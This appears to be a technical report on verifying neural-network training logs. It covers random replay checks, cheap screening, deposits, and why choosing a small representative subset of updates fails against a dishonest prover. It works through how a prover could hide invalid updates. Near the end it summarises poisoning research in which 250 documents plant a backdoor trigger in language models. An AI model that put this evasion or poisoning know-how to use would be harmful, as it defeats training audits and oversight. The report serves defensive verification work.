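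The weights in the example bounce along x because the curvature there is exactly 2/η. The swings would die out if the curvature were lower and grow if it were higher. In full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, a state researchers call the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes training in this state by the smooth path that the weights follow on average, without the swings around it. The theory is still developing, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) brings several such descriptions together.

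At the edge of stability, it is hard to tell how important any single update is. In the two-weight example, the updates along x alternate between −2 and +2, so each cancels the one before and their combined effect over many steps is close to zero, although each is much larger than the useful movement along y. A central flow describes where a stretch of training leads, but the verifier has to decide whether each step was correct, and averaging removes the details it needs to do that.

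Until recently, researchers could measure curvature only in small networks, because the usual methods can require hundreds of passes and do not work with the fast attention software used for language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, replaced them with a simple search. Starting from the current weights, they move along the update's direction, doubling or halving the step until they find the smallest learning rate η_c at which the loss rises. They define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c. For plain gradient descent on a loss that is exactly quadratic, this equals

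Σ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σ cᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the curvature in direction i and cᵢ is here the part of the gradient in that direction. In the two-weight example, it is (400 × 20 + 1 × 0.1)/401, or about 19.95, close to the steepest curvature of 20 because nearly all of the gradient lies along x.

The search takes five or six forward passes. Kalra and colleagues used it to track curvature through the published checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, and found that curvature continued to rise during training at that scale. In smaller language models trained with AdamW, the steepest curvature fell as the learning rate rose, stayed near the edge while the learning rate was constant, and rose again when the learning rate fell.

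This is a large improvement for research but of little use for selecting updates to replay. Five or six forward passes take about as much computation as two training steps, so measuring a single-step update takes about twice as much computation as replaying it. The measure saves computation only if an update covers many steps. Its value also varies with the learning rate, which the prover sets, and an unusual value would not show whether the update was valid.

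### How the optimiser matters

Most training runs raise the learning rate gradually at the start, a phase called warm-up, and reduce it towards the end. Since the learning rate multiplies the update, the largest updates tend to occur when the learning rate is highest. Jia and colleagues reduced this concentration by ranking updates separately within each epoch and selecting the Q largest from each. But if a language model trains for only one epoch, this rule selects just Q updates from the entire run, perhaps five out of 100,000, and most likely from the period just after warm-up.

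Momentum makes an abnormal gradient harder to spot. With momentum of 0.9, only a tenth of a gradient's total effect arrives in the step that computed it, and the rest follows in later steps. Suppose the gradients are independent and all have the same length except one, which is three times as long. In plain gradient descent, its update is also three times as long. With momentum, the update is only about 1.6 times as long as usual, because it consists largely of earlier gradients.

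Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the root of its average squared gradient, so the updates would be almost the same if every gradient in a run were a hundred times larger. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 for the two averages, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that no sequence of gradients can move a weight by more than about 7.3 times the learning rate in one step, apart from weight decay. The size of an update is therefore a poor measure of how much the model could learn from an honest batch.

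The same limit can expose a false update without a replay. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, two independently trained ResNet-20 models were 71.5 apart, or about 0.14 per weight. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.001, one step could move a weight by at most 0.0073, so an update that jumped from one model to the other would be about 19 times too large. A false update within the limit would still pass, and the verifier would have to judge separately whether the declared learning rate is plausible.

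Adam also changes the meaning of curvature. Because it rescales the gradient, the relevant curvature is that of the rescaled loss. Kalra and colleagues calculate that its edge of stability is at

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ is the momentum setting. For gradient descent without momentum, the corresponding value is 2/η − γ. With β₁ = 0.9 the last factor is 19, so the same number can indicate instability under one optimiser and a comfortable margin under another.

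Muon removes most of the information that remains in an update's size. It collects the gradients of a layer's weight matrix in a momentum matrix, which stretches some directions more than others. It then replaces this matrix with one that stretches the same directions equally. If the original factors were 100 and 1, both become 1. The update to a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights then has a length of √1,000 (about 32) times the learning rate, whether the gradient was large or small. In practice, the software only approximates the new matrix, so the lengths vary slightly, and AdamW usually updates some of the weights.

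Ranking honest Muon updates by size would therefore mostly reflect the learning-rate schedule and small approximation errors. As with Adam, a jump far longer than expected would be easy to notice, but a faulty update of normal length would not affect the ranking. The curvature pattern also persists with Muon, in an altered form. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* reports that in a 130-million-weight model, a version of the steepest curvature adapted to Muon approached 2/η at all four learning rates tested, but the curvature at which a step stops lowering the loss was considerably lower. With gradient descent on a simple quadratic loss, the two values can be equal, so a threshold derived for one optimiser cannot be assumed to hold for another.

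### Important to the model or informative to the verifier

An update can strongly influence the model and still be a poor choice for replay. The updates in the first few hundred steps of Pythia-410M had an exceptionally strong influence on the result, but that is no reason to think the prover computed them incorrectly. If the verifier is already almost certain that they are valid, it will learn very little by replaying them. Replaying an update from the middle of the run is much more likely to reveal a problem if the prover had a motive to skip that part, even if the update had hardly any influence on the result.

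An update's influence helps a verifier judge how serious a fault there would be. Suppose an early update has a 0.1% chance of being invalid and would do 50 units of damage to the model if it were, while a middle update has a 5% chance but would do only 2 units. The expected damage is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 for the early update and 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 for the middle one, so even a verifier who cares only about the model should replay the middle one first. For a regulator who counts missing computation, a fault at either step is equally serious, so the middle update is 50 times as useful to check because it is 50 times as likely to be invalid.

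A replay also provides more evidence if faults come in groups. If a provider skips work in blocks of 100 steps, finding one update valid makes it likely that the other 99 in its block are valid too, however little any of them influenced the model. Whether faults are grouped depends on how the provider operates, and a verifier can't infer that from the gradients and curvature of an honest run.

The probabilities also change if the prover knows which updates the verifier will replay. If the verifier announces that it will always replay the middle update, the chance of finding a fault there may fall from 5% to almost zero, while the update's influence on the model stays the same.

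## Why the smallest subset is hard to find

Fang and colleagues call it difficult to select a representative subset, but they do not separate the possible reasons, of which there are at least four. The verifier may lack the information to choose. It may have the information but no fast way to find the smallest subset. It may need to know how training would have gone without certain updates. Choosing may also take more computation than it saves. Proofs support the first two reasons, each under a stated assumption, while counting steps and experiments provide the evidence for the other two.

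### What an inspection can't rule out

Suppose the verifier decides which updates to replay using features of the log that take less computation to obtain than replay does. These might include the size of each update, the angle between neighbouring updates and the learning rate. The argument below shows how informative these features would have to be. It is this report's own and is not from the paper by Fang and colleagues.

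Let φ(L) be the features that a fixed rule uses to select updates from a log L. Take an honest log L₀, and suppose that for every position i from 1 to T there is a log Lᵢ in which only update i is invalid and φ(Lᵢ) = φ(L₀). The rule then selects the same subset S for L₀ and every Lᵢ. If S does not contain update i, every update that the verifier replays in Lᵢ passes, and the verifier accepts an invalid log. S must therefore contain every update, so it is the whole log.

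Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. If a rule replays an average of B updates in a run of T, the probabilities of selecting each update add up to B, so at least one update has a probability of at most B/T. With 1,000 replays on average in a run of 78,000 updates, a lone fault at that update goes undetected at least 98.7% of the time.

The argument depends on logs like Lᵢ existing, and they are very easy to make if the features depend only on the weights and settings. The prover trains honestly and then lists the wrong batch at step i, perhaps to hide that it used prohibited data there. Every checkpoint, update size and angle matches an honest run exactly. The other updates pass because each replay starts from genuine weights and uses the right batch. Only update i fails, if the gradients from the listed batch and the real one differ by more than the tolerance. When Suliman and colleagues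 replaced whole batches, the differences were well above the noise of honest replays.

A verifier could also check that the list of batches includes every example once per epoch. The prover can still pass this check by swapping two entries in the same epoch, which makes two updates invalid. A rule that skips two updates in the same epoch would miss a swap between them, so the rule can skip at most one update per epoch. For the ResNet-20 run, that leaves 78,000 − 200 = 77,800 updates to replay.

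Choi and colleagues proposed deriving the data order from a hash, which prevents the exchange. However, the prover can still train on a different batch at step i and list the prescribed one. The weights then look like those of an honest run with a slightly different order, but they aren't identical to those of any honest run with the prescribed order, so the exact argument no longer applies. The limit of B/T still holds approximately if the features have practically the same distribution in both cases.

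The premise fails if the features always reveal an invalid update, which they could do only if they involved the listed examples. For instance, the verifier could measure the loss on 8 of the 128 images in a batch before and after the step, to see whether it fell as much as it should. This takes 16 forward passes on single images, while a training step takes the equivalent of 384, so the test uses about 4% of the computation of a replay. It might well detect that the prover used a completely different batch. But if the prover changed only one image, a random sample of 8 would miss it 94% of the time.

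Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, measured how well simple features point to faults. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights for 200 steps using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They scored each step by how far its change in loss and its update size were from their medians. The highest-scoring group contained 9 of the 15 steps at which they had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 at which they had skipped the update. The provider also reports these signals itself. A commitment stops it from changing them later, but it can submit false, unremarkable values from the start.

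Suppose a rule never accepts an invalid log but skips some updates of an honest one. If another log had the same features as the honest log and faults only in the skipped updates, the rule would accept it, so no such log can exist. The features must therefore rule out faults in every update that the verifier doesn't replay, and anyone who claims to have found a small representative subset has to show that they do.

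### Finding the smallest subset when the possible faults are known

Suppose instead that the verifier has a complete list of possible fault patterns. Choosing the smallest representative subset is then the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems it can also solve quickly. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can quickly find the smallest hitting set in every case.

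An obvious shortcut is the greedy method. It picks the update that belongs to the most patterns, removes those patterns from the list, and repeats until none are left. This doesn't always find the smallest subset. Suppose a log of six updates has these possible fault patterns:

{1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {1, 6}, {2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 6}, {2, 5}.

Update 3 belongs to four of the patterns, updates 1 and 2 to three each, and the rest to two each, so the greedy method picks update 3 first. This leaves {1, 6} and {2, 5}, which have no update in common, so the method has to pick two more, for a total of three. Updates 1 and 2 would have been enough, because every pattern contains at least one of them.

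With n patterns, the greedy subset is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times as large as the smallest one, or roughly ln n + 0.58 times. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee much better in general. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (Dinur and Steurer, 2013) proved that it is NP-hard to come within a factor of (1 − α) ln n, for any α above zero. The proof is for set cover, which is the same problem in another form, with each update "covering" the patterns it belongs to. An earlier proof by Uriel Feige needed a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021) explains that Dinur and Steurer removed the need for that assumption by proving the part of a later conjecture that the argument required.

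P ≠ NP is the right assumption to rely on here, because a popular stronger one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has turned out to be false. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Researchers used it to argue that many other problems take exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that also disproves its strong form, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that the consequences people drew from the hypothesis have lost that support but are not thereby false. The NP-hardness of hitting set never depended on the hypothesis.

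P ≠ NP has not yet been proved. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as long considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

In practice, this difficulty is the least serious of the four. With a million possible patterns, the greedy subset is at most about 14.4 times as large as the smallest one. If 200 updates were enough for the ResNet-20 run, the greedy method would choose no more than about 2,900, or less than 4% of the log, which would be few enough for most verifiers.

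NP-hardness also describes the worst case, and many plausible faults are easier to handle. If every possible fault covers an unbroken stretch of updates, the verifier can find the smallest subset exactly. It takes the stretch that ends first, selects its last update, discards every stretch that contains this update, and repeats.

Compiling a complete list of possible fault patterns is much harder than using one. A log of 78,000 updates has 2^78,000 − 1 possible patterns, a number with more than 23,000 digits. To shorten the list, the verifier has to know something about how provers cheat or how machines fail, and no algorithm for hitting sets can provide that knowledge.

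### Measuring what would have happened without an update

A verifier looking for the updates that mattered most to the final model has to recompute all T − i later steps to measure the exact effect of leaving out update i. Doing this for every update takes T(T − 1)/2 steps. For the ResNet-20 run, that is about 3 billion steps, equivalent to 39,000 full replays.

Testing the updates one at a time isn't enough either, because redundant updates each seem unnecessary. Suppose leaving out update 1 or update 2 alone doesn't change the loss, but leaving out both raises it by 1. Leaving out update 3 raises the loss by 0.6, regardless of which others are left out. Updates 1 and 2 have the largest joint effect of any pair, but choosing the two updates with the largest separate effects would select update 3 and only one of them.

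The ResNet-20 run has about 3 billion pairs of updates. For a random pair, the verifier would have to recompute about two thirds of the run on average, so testing every pair would take as much computation as about 2 billion full replays. Considering groups of every size makes this worse, because T updates have 2^T subsets. This shows only that brute force is impractical, since a cleverer method might not need to test each group separately.

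Researchers have run into the same problem with training examples. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) examines how to find the group of examples whose removal would most change a model's behaviour. It shows that ranking examples by their individual influence can fail because a group's influence is not the sum of its members' influences. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples to the estimate of a group's influence. Finding the best group exactly is still intractable with this improved estimate, so the method repeatedly adds the example that helps most alongside those already in the group.

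First-order estimates avoid retraining. They measure how the final result responds to a tiny change in each example's weight, scale this up to complete removal, and add the effects. This works if training responds almost linearly. Earlier work had found that the estimates become less accurate as a larger share of the data is removed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) kept that share fixed, at 1% in its main tests, and compared the estimates with actual retraining on a 152-million-parameter model. It found that they failed as the number of training steps grew. The estimates are therefore least reliable on long runs, where a verifier has most to gain from a small subset.

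A first-order estimate also has to trace effects back through every training step, so it takes at least as much computation as a full replay.

### When choosing takes too much computation

The requirement of Fang and colleagues that a representative subset must save computation overall can be written as an inequality. Let c be the computation needed to inspect one update, as a fraction of the computation needed to replay it. If the verifier inspects all T updates and then replays the subset S, the condition is

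cT + |S| < T, or |S| < (1 − c)T.

If c is 1 or more, even an empty subset doesn't satisfy this. That rules out the curvature measure of Kalra and colleagues for single-step updates, where c is about 2.

Even when a measure passes, it may save little computation. *ExPLAIND* (2025) breaks down a model's predictions into contributions from individual training steps, and ranks the steps by how much each changed the loss on a separate batch. The top 60% of steps were enough to reconstruct the predictions closely. Suppose a verifier used this ranking to choose which steps to replay. Measuring the loss after each step takes one forward pass, or about a third of the computation of a training step if the separate batch is as large as a training batch. With the replays, the total would be 0.33 + 0.60 = 0.93 of a full replay, so the verifier would save 7% of the computation and leave 40% of the updates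 unchecked.

The smallest subset isn't always the one that takes the least computation to check. In *ReplayAudit*, the provider records something about every step but saves the full state only at intervals, so the verifier has to start from the last saved state before the step it wants to check. If the provider saves every ten steps, the verifier has to replay 30 steps to check steps 10, 20 and 30, but only 10 to check all of the first ten steps, if it replays them in one pass.

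Xia and colleagues timed complete audits on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They compared uniform random selection with a method that took extra samples from steps with unusual scores. For each method, they set the number of samples to give at least a 90% chance of selecting a faulty step, using knowledge of where the faults were that a real verifier would not have. The extra samples reduced the median audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered learning rate. They increased it by 38% for five skipped updates, because none of those updates were in the high-scoring group that received the extra samples. A verifier who guesses wrongly about the likely fault can therefore do more work than one who selects steps uniformly at random.

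### Missing theory or a hostile prover

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably robust scheme until there is a better theory of how deep networks train. They note that researchers who study optimisers have worked on similar questions for years without settling them.

Some parts of the problem do require better theory. A verifier needs a theory of numerical noise to set the best tolerance, and a theory of training to know whether a stolen model makes a valid log easier to forge. If only large errors in the final weights matter, theory could also identify the steps at which errors fade. But for selecting a representative subset, a simple example suggests that a lack of theory isn't the main obstacle.

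Consider a model with one weight W, where the loss on an example x is ½(W − x)² and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step moves W a tenth of the way towards x. Existing theory fully describes where this optimiser converges, how fast, and how quickly an error shrinks. Suppose the log gives W = 2 and lists the example x = 5. The correct next weight is 2 + 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 2.3, but the prover used x = 3 instead and logged 2.1.

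The value 2.1 looks normal because honest training on that other example produces exactly the same value. The verifier can find the fault only by computing the step for x = 5, which is a replay. The prover could have swapped the example at any of the T steps, and a full understanding of the optimiser doesn't reveal which. A theory of honest training describes which updates are normal, but a hostile prover can submit a normal update that belongs to the wrong batch.

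Even here, theory could help by providing a formula for the combined effect of many steps. If every step used the same example, the weight after n steps would be x + 0.9ⁿ(W₀ − x), and the verifier could check a thousand steps with one formula. A comparable formula for deep networks would make verification far easier, but it would also let developers skip most of their training steps, so they would probably stop training the way they do now. It would not identify a representative subset either, since the verifier could use it to check the whole run.

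A proof can also rely on assumptions about what a dishonest prover can't do, where knowledge of training alone isn't enough. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a thief can't reach the stolen weights with less computation than the owner used, unless the training algorithm itself steers towards them. It also assumes that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more computation than running a training step. The paper uses these assumptions to derive differences between honest and forged records, without a general theory of deep-network optimisation. Its scheme decides which of several claimants trained a model, so it doesn't establish that every update in a log is valid.

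If nobody is trying to deceive the verifier, faults are accidental and aren't placed to avoid the updates it replays. The verifier then needs to know which faults occur and how they spread through a run. Measurements of hardware and software failures would probably help more with this than a theory of optimisation.

### What would settle the problem

A positive answer would specify the features, the selection rule and the kinds of prover it covers, and prove that no such prover can keep all its faults outside the selected updates while making the features look like those of an honest run. As in cryptography, it would be enough to prove that finding a deceptive log takes more computation than the prover has or would save by cheating, even if such logs exist. Selecting and replaying the updates would also have to take less computation than a full replay.

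A negative answer would prove that a prover can hide a lone fault at almost any position from every inspection that takes less computation than replay. The example of the wrongly listed batch already proves this for inspections limited to weights and settings. Extending it to all inspections would be much harder, and may be impossible. A well-known method checks the product of two large matrices with far fewer operations than multiplying them, and computing a gradient consists largely of such products. If a verifier can check each update this way, it no longer needs a representative subset. *Training Witnesses* (2026) is one proposal for covering every update, although the verifier's work still grows in proportion to the length of the run.

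A brief search of preprints and the web found no paper from 2023 to late 2026 that tries to construct a subset satisfying Definition 4, but it may have missed one. Recent schemes mostly choose their checks at random. Su and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues, check random parts of a single log. In *SEDULity* (2025), a scheme for blockchains, each committee member independently picks random stages of training to repeat. *ReplayAudit* comes closest to the original idea because it uses properties of the updates to guide the choice. But the choice is still partly random, and the scheme offers only a probability of finding a fault, while Definition 4 requires certainty.

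## Random checks and cheap screening in place of a representative subset

A verifier that accepts a known chance of missing invalid updates doesn't need a subset that works for every fault pattern. It can choose updates at random, so that the prover can't arrange the faults to avoid being checked. The chance of missing the faults depends mainly on how many updates are invalid. Random checks therefore work well against a prover that skips much of the training, but poorly against one that only needs to change a little of it.

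### The chance of missing every fault

Suppose m of the T updates in a log are invalid, and the verifier replays q different updates chosen at random. The first one is valid with probability (T − m)/T. If it is, T − m − 1 of the remaining T − 1 updates are valid, so the second is valid with probability (T − m − 1)/(T − 1), and so on. The probability that all q replays pass is

(T − m)/T × (T − m − 1)/(T − 1) × … × (T − m − q + 1)/(T − q + 1) ≤ (1 − m/T)^q.

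The inequality holds because each valid update the verifier removes raises the share of invalid updates among those that remain, so no factor exceeds the first.

If 1% of the updates are invalid, 299 random checks miss them all with probability at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. This bound depends only on the invalid share, m/T, so 299 checks have at least a 95% chance of catching an invalid update whether the run has 78,000 steps or 78 million. When the share is small, a 95% chance requires roughly 3T/m checks.

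For a log of 1,000 updates with 10 invalid ones, the exact formula gives 258 checks for 95% detection and 497 for 99.9%. Certainty takes T − m + 1 = 991 checks, about twice as many as 99.9% detection. The table shows the same comparison for the ResNet-20 run of 78,000 updates.

| Invalid updates | Random checks for 95% detection | Checks for certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 7,800 | 29 | 70,201 |
| 780 | about 300 | 77,221 |
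| 78 | about 2,900 | 77,923 |
| 1 | 74,100 | 78,000 |

If only one of the T updates is invalid, q random checks find it with probability q/T, which is why 200 random checks have a 0.26% chance of catching a splice. Random checking here saves almost no work compared with checking every update.

Jin and colleagues note that the detection rate of a single audit understates the deterrent, because a provider who cheats repeatedly faces a new random check each time. In their example, a client who checks 10 of 1,000 blocks, 100 of them compromised, detects the fraud about 65% of the time. Even if each audit had only a 5% chance of detecting fraud, a provider who cheated on 50 jobs would have a 92% chance of being caught at least once, though a single bad model could still harm a client.

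### Drawing after the prover has committed

The formula assumes that the faults are in place before the verifier chooses which q updates to check. A prover who knew the choice in advance could compute those updates honestly and invent the rest. The verifier must therefore choose the updates after the prover has committed to the log, using randomness the prover could not have predicted. In the protocol of Xia and colleagues, the auditor combines the fingerprint of the committed log with the next number from a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular times. Su and colleagues use a beacon or the hash of a later blockchain block in the same way.

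The fingerprint alone would not be enough to set the draw, because the prover could work out the draw itself, make a harmless change to the log if the draw was unfavourable, and try again. With a 5% chance of escaping each time, it would need about 20 attempts on average to escape.

If the verifier draws its checks only after training ends, the prover has to store every checkpoint until then. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Their prover commits to one epoch at a time, learns which parts of that epoch the verifier wants, and deletes the rest. They point out that if the total number of checks is fixed at ten, a prover who has seen the tenth draw knows it can fabricate the rest of the run without being checked. The last of ten random positions falls on average ten elevenths of the way through, which leaves about 9% of the run unprotected. They suggest selecting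 each part independently with the same probability. The number of checks then varies from run to run, but the prover can't use one draw to predict later ones.

The commitment also has to link the updates into one chain. Otherwise a prover could commit to updates from an honest run and deliver a model from a different one, and every replay would pass. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not yet prevent this. In Su and colleagues' design, each interval starts from the same stored state that ended the previous one, and the verifiers compare the first and last states with the declared starting model and the delivered model. A switch between runs must then appear as an invalid update somewhere in the log, although a random sample of updates can still miss it.

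### Screening every update

Random draws do not use the information in the log about where faults might be. A screen is a test that takes much less computation than replay, so the verifier can apply it to every update. The verifier can then reject suspicious runs directly or use the results to choose which updates to replay.

SciCheck, built by Nguyen and colleagues, replays ten random segments and also screens the gradient statistics that the prover reports. For the screen, the verifier first trains its own reference network with the declared settings and records gradient statistics at every step. A second model learns what these statistics normally look like and scores the prover's.

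Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a simple classifier for physics data, an image classifier and an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input). The verifier's F1 scores were 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976. F1 combines the share of dishonest runs that the verifier rejected with the share of its rejections that were correct. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that rejected every run would have scored 0.40 in these tests.

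The replays accounted for nearly all of this. Without the statistics, they did equally well on two of the networks and slightly better on the image classifier (0.922), because the statistics had caused some false alarms. These scores are averages, and results were weaker, between 0.64 and 0.79, for runs in which the prover had invented only the last tenth.

One of the statistics works well against tampering that reverses the signs of randomly chosen gradient entries. It divides the square of the average entry by the average of the squared entries, which measures how far the entries agree in sign. Reversing a share s of the signs multiplies the average by 1 − 2s and leaves the squares unchanged, so the statistic falls to (1 − 2s)² of its honest value, which is 64% for s = 0.1 and 16% for s = 0.3. With the settings used, this check rejected every run with s = 0.3 or more, but few or none with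 s = 0.1.

The statistical detectors were at best slightly better than guessing at spotting invented training. The forger copied statistics from the genuine part of the run and added a little noise. When Nguyen and colleagues compared a random fabricated run with a random honest one, each detector rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A better detector would not solve this, because a prover can submit the statistics of a separate, entirely honest run.

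Because of the reference run, the whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the network. The replays for one submission took less than 1.5 seconds, while retraining the mid-sized networks took 6 to 25 seconds. A verifier who skipped the reference run would still need some honest training to measure the tolerance, but probably much less than a full run.

Choi and colleagues avoid the problem of false reports by having the verifier compute the screening measure from the logged weights. The measure relies on a language model doing unusually well on data it has just seen. For each segment, the verifier samples 1% of the listed data and measures how much this advantage grew between the checkpoints before and after the segment. It does the same for examples the prover held out of training.

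The comparison gives an upper limit on how much of the listed data the prover skipped. Skipped examples behave like unseen ones, so if 10% of the unseen examples fall below some level of growth, about 10% of the skipped examples should too. If 3% of all the listed examples fall below that level, the prover can have skipped at most 0.03/0.10 = 30% of the listed examples. In tests on GPT-2, this limit distinguished honest segments even from those where the prover had left out only 5% of the data. A high limit doesn't prove that the prover skipped anything, so Choi and colleagues use it to select segments for replay.

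The same measure exposed forged checkpoints placed on a straight line between two genuine ones, because the forgeries showed no sign of the data that supposedly produced them. It can't reveal data that the prover left off the list, since the verifier doesn't know what to test. Enough unlisted data may still show up in the size of a segment's weight change. Adding 50% more text of the same kind to one segment visibly increased that size, as did adding 5% of computer code.

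This screen is worthwhile because the segments were long. In the GPT-2 run, replaying one of the 18 segments takes 5.6% of the whole run's computation, while screening all 18 takes 1.3%.

A less reliable screen can still guide the replays, as when Xia and colleagues take extra samples from steps with unusual scores, but the verifier also has to draw some updates at random. Suppose 5 of 200 steps are invalid and the verifier checks ten. Uniform sampling has a 22.8% chance of selecting at least one invalid step. If the verifier instead takes five checks from the 20 highest-scoring steps and five from the rest of the log, Xia and colleagues' formula gives an 83% chance when all the invalid steps are in the high-scoring group, but only 12% when none are. The random part of the sample therefore has to be large enough to give acceptable protection by itself.

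### Comparing gradients over random intervals

OVIG, by Su and colleagues, is designed to work even when the verifiers don't have the same hardware as the provider. A committee of verifiers replays randomly drawn training intervals. For each interval, they compute the gradient on the same batch at the replayed end weights and at the logged end weights, then subtract one gradient from the other entry by entry.

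OVIG sorts the differences by size and sets a separate limit for each of a series of percentiles, such as the median and the 90th, instead of a single tolerance for the overall distance. Separate limits make it harder to hide a large change in a few entries, which an overall distance can blur. The limits come from honest replays on ten types of GPU and include a threefold safety margin. The committee can check a random sample of the entries, again drawn after the commitment. For a layer with 24.9 million weights, a sample of 200,000 made this part of the check about 200 times faster and hardly changed the limits.

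Su and colleagues tested OVIG against attacks that included dropped data, outdated gradients, lower precision and altered inputs, and none succeeded. In the most demanding test, the attacker knew the limits and changed selected predictions as much as they allowed. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, this worked for 86% of the chosen examples without any check and for none with OVIG. A check based on straight-line distance between weights let all of these changes through when each interval covered 2,000 steps.

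These results apply to intervals that the committee opens. A tampered interval that nobody draws will pass, however precise the comparison is.

For a run of a million steps, Su and colleagues recommend intervals of about 2,000 steps. If a committee of five checks 5% of the intervals, the system adds 14.3% to the computation of unverified training. Saving once per interval instead of at every step reduces the prover's storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. Long intervals also reduce the number of separate draws, since 5% of 500 intervals is only 25.

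If one interval is invalid, the committee finds it 5% of the time. If the provider skips an unbroken tenth of the run, about 50 intervals are invalid, and 25 draws miss all of them about 7% of the time. Drawing the same number of steps (50,000) individually would make it practically impossible to miss the skipped tenth. But loading and authenticating the evidence for so many separate steps would raise total computation to about 16.5 times that of training alone.

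Each extra draw also gives an honest provider another chance to fail. When Su and colleagues measured limits in one setting and applied them in another, the limits rejected an average of 0.055% of honest intervals. If such errors are independent, 25 draws would reject about 1.4% of honest runs. The highest rejection rate was 1.1% of honest intervals, when limits from a mathematics dataset were applied to general instructions. At that rate, 25 draws would reject about a quarter of honest runs, so a provider with a deposit at stake would want the limits measured on the actual task.

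### Making cheating unprofitable

If a provider cheats only to save money, the verifier can deter it by making cheating unprofitable on average, even if most attempts go uncaught. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for blockchains that pay people to train models. The prover posts a hash of the weights after each stage of training, and the verifier then repeats a few randomly chosen stages.

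In the simplest case, a prover spends M to train honestly and receives a payment R if its log passes. Skipping a share x of the stages saves it xM, but a single random check catches it with probability x, so it loses xR on average. The prover only takes the job if R is larger than M, so one check makes skipping any amount unprofitable, however many stages there are. For example, if the payment is $200 and honest training costs $100, skipping a tenth of the training saves the prover $10 but loses it $20 on average.

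Cheating is more attractive when several provers race and only the first to finish gets paid, because skipping stages also improves the chance of winning. Zhao and colleagues proved that the number of checks needed in such a race grows only with the logarithm of the number of stages, or stays constant if a prover caught cheating also forfeits a deposit. With 1,000 stages, a payment of twice the cost, and a race in which each extra 1% of honest work lowers the chance of winning by at most about 1% of its value, their conditions require 16 checks without a deposit, or two if the deposit equals the payment.

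Verifiers also need an incentive to do the checks, because if the scheme works and nobody cheats, a paid verifier can approve every log without looking and almost always be right. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the prover train a secret selection of stages with different random seeds, and they pay verifiers to identify those stages. In their tests, the prover did this for 20% of the 1,000 stages, and each verifier checked 50 stages. Checking took each verifier 6.1% of the training time, or about 31% for all five.

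These calculations break down if the prover gains something from the wrong model itself. Su and colleagues include such a gain, V, in the condition for their own deposit, L:

(p − f)(R + L) > money saved + (1 − p)V,

where p is the chance of catching the fault and f is the chance of rejecting an honest run. For their example of a million-step run with 5% of the intervals checked, they calculate a deposit of about $493. Now suppose that tampering with a single interval is worth $1 million to the provider. With p = 5% and f = 0.5%, the deposit would have to be about $21 million.

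Zhao and colleagues also discuss provers with outside motives. By their formula, a prover with 120 dishonest stages out of 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of escaping a verifier who checks 50 stages. The formula does not guarantee this for a prover with ten dishonest stages. To limit the damage that ten stages could do, they suggest that the prover publish a compressed version of each checkpoint that approximately preserves the distances between checkpoints, so the verifier can look for unusually large updates. This check would miss an update of ordinary size, and they leave its details to future work.

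### How few updates can do harm

The main objection to random checks is that a few updates may be enough to do serious damage. The best evidence comes from research on poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to the training data to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered poisoned documents at random through the data to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

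With the batch size of 491,520 tokens that Choi and colleagues used, training the 13-billion-weight model on about 260 billion tokens takes roughly 529,000 updates. The poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, and if 250 of them are scattered at random, nearly every one falls in a different batch. If the prover has left them off the list of training data, about 250 updates are invalid, or 0.047% of the run. Detecting at least one invalid update with 95% probability takes about 6,300 random checks.

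Training the smallest model takes about 24,400 updates with the same batch size, so the same 250 documents affect about 1% of them. With 299 checks, the chance of detecting the tampering is 95% for this model but only 13% for the largest. A fixed number of checks becomes less effective as runs grow, because the number of documents an attacker needs stays the same.

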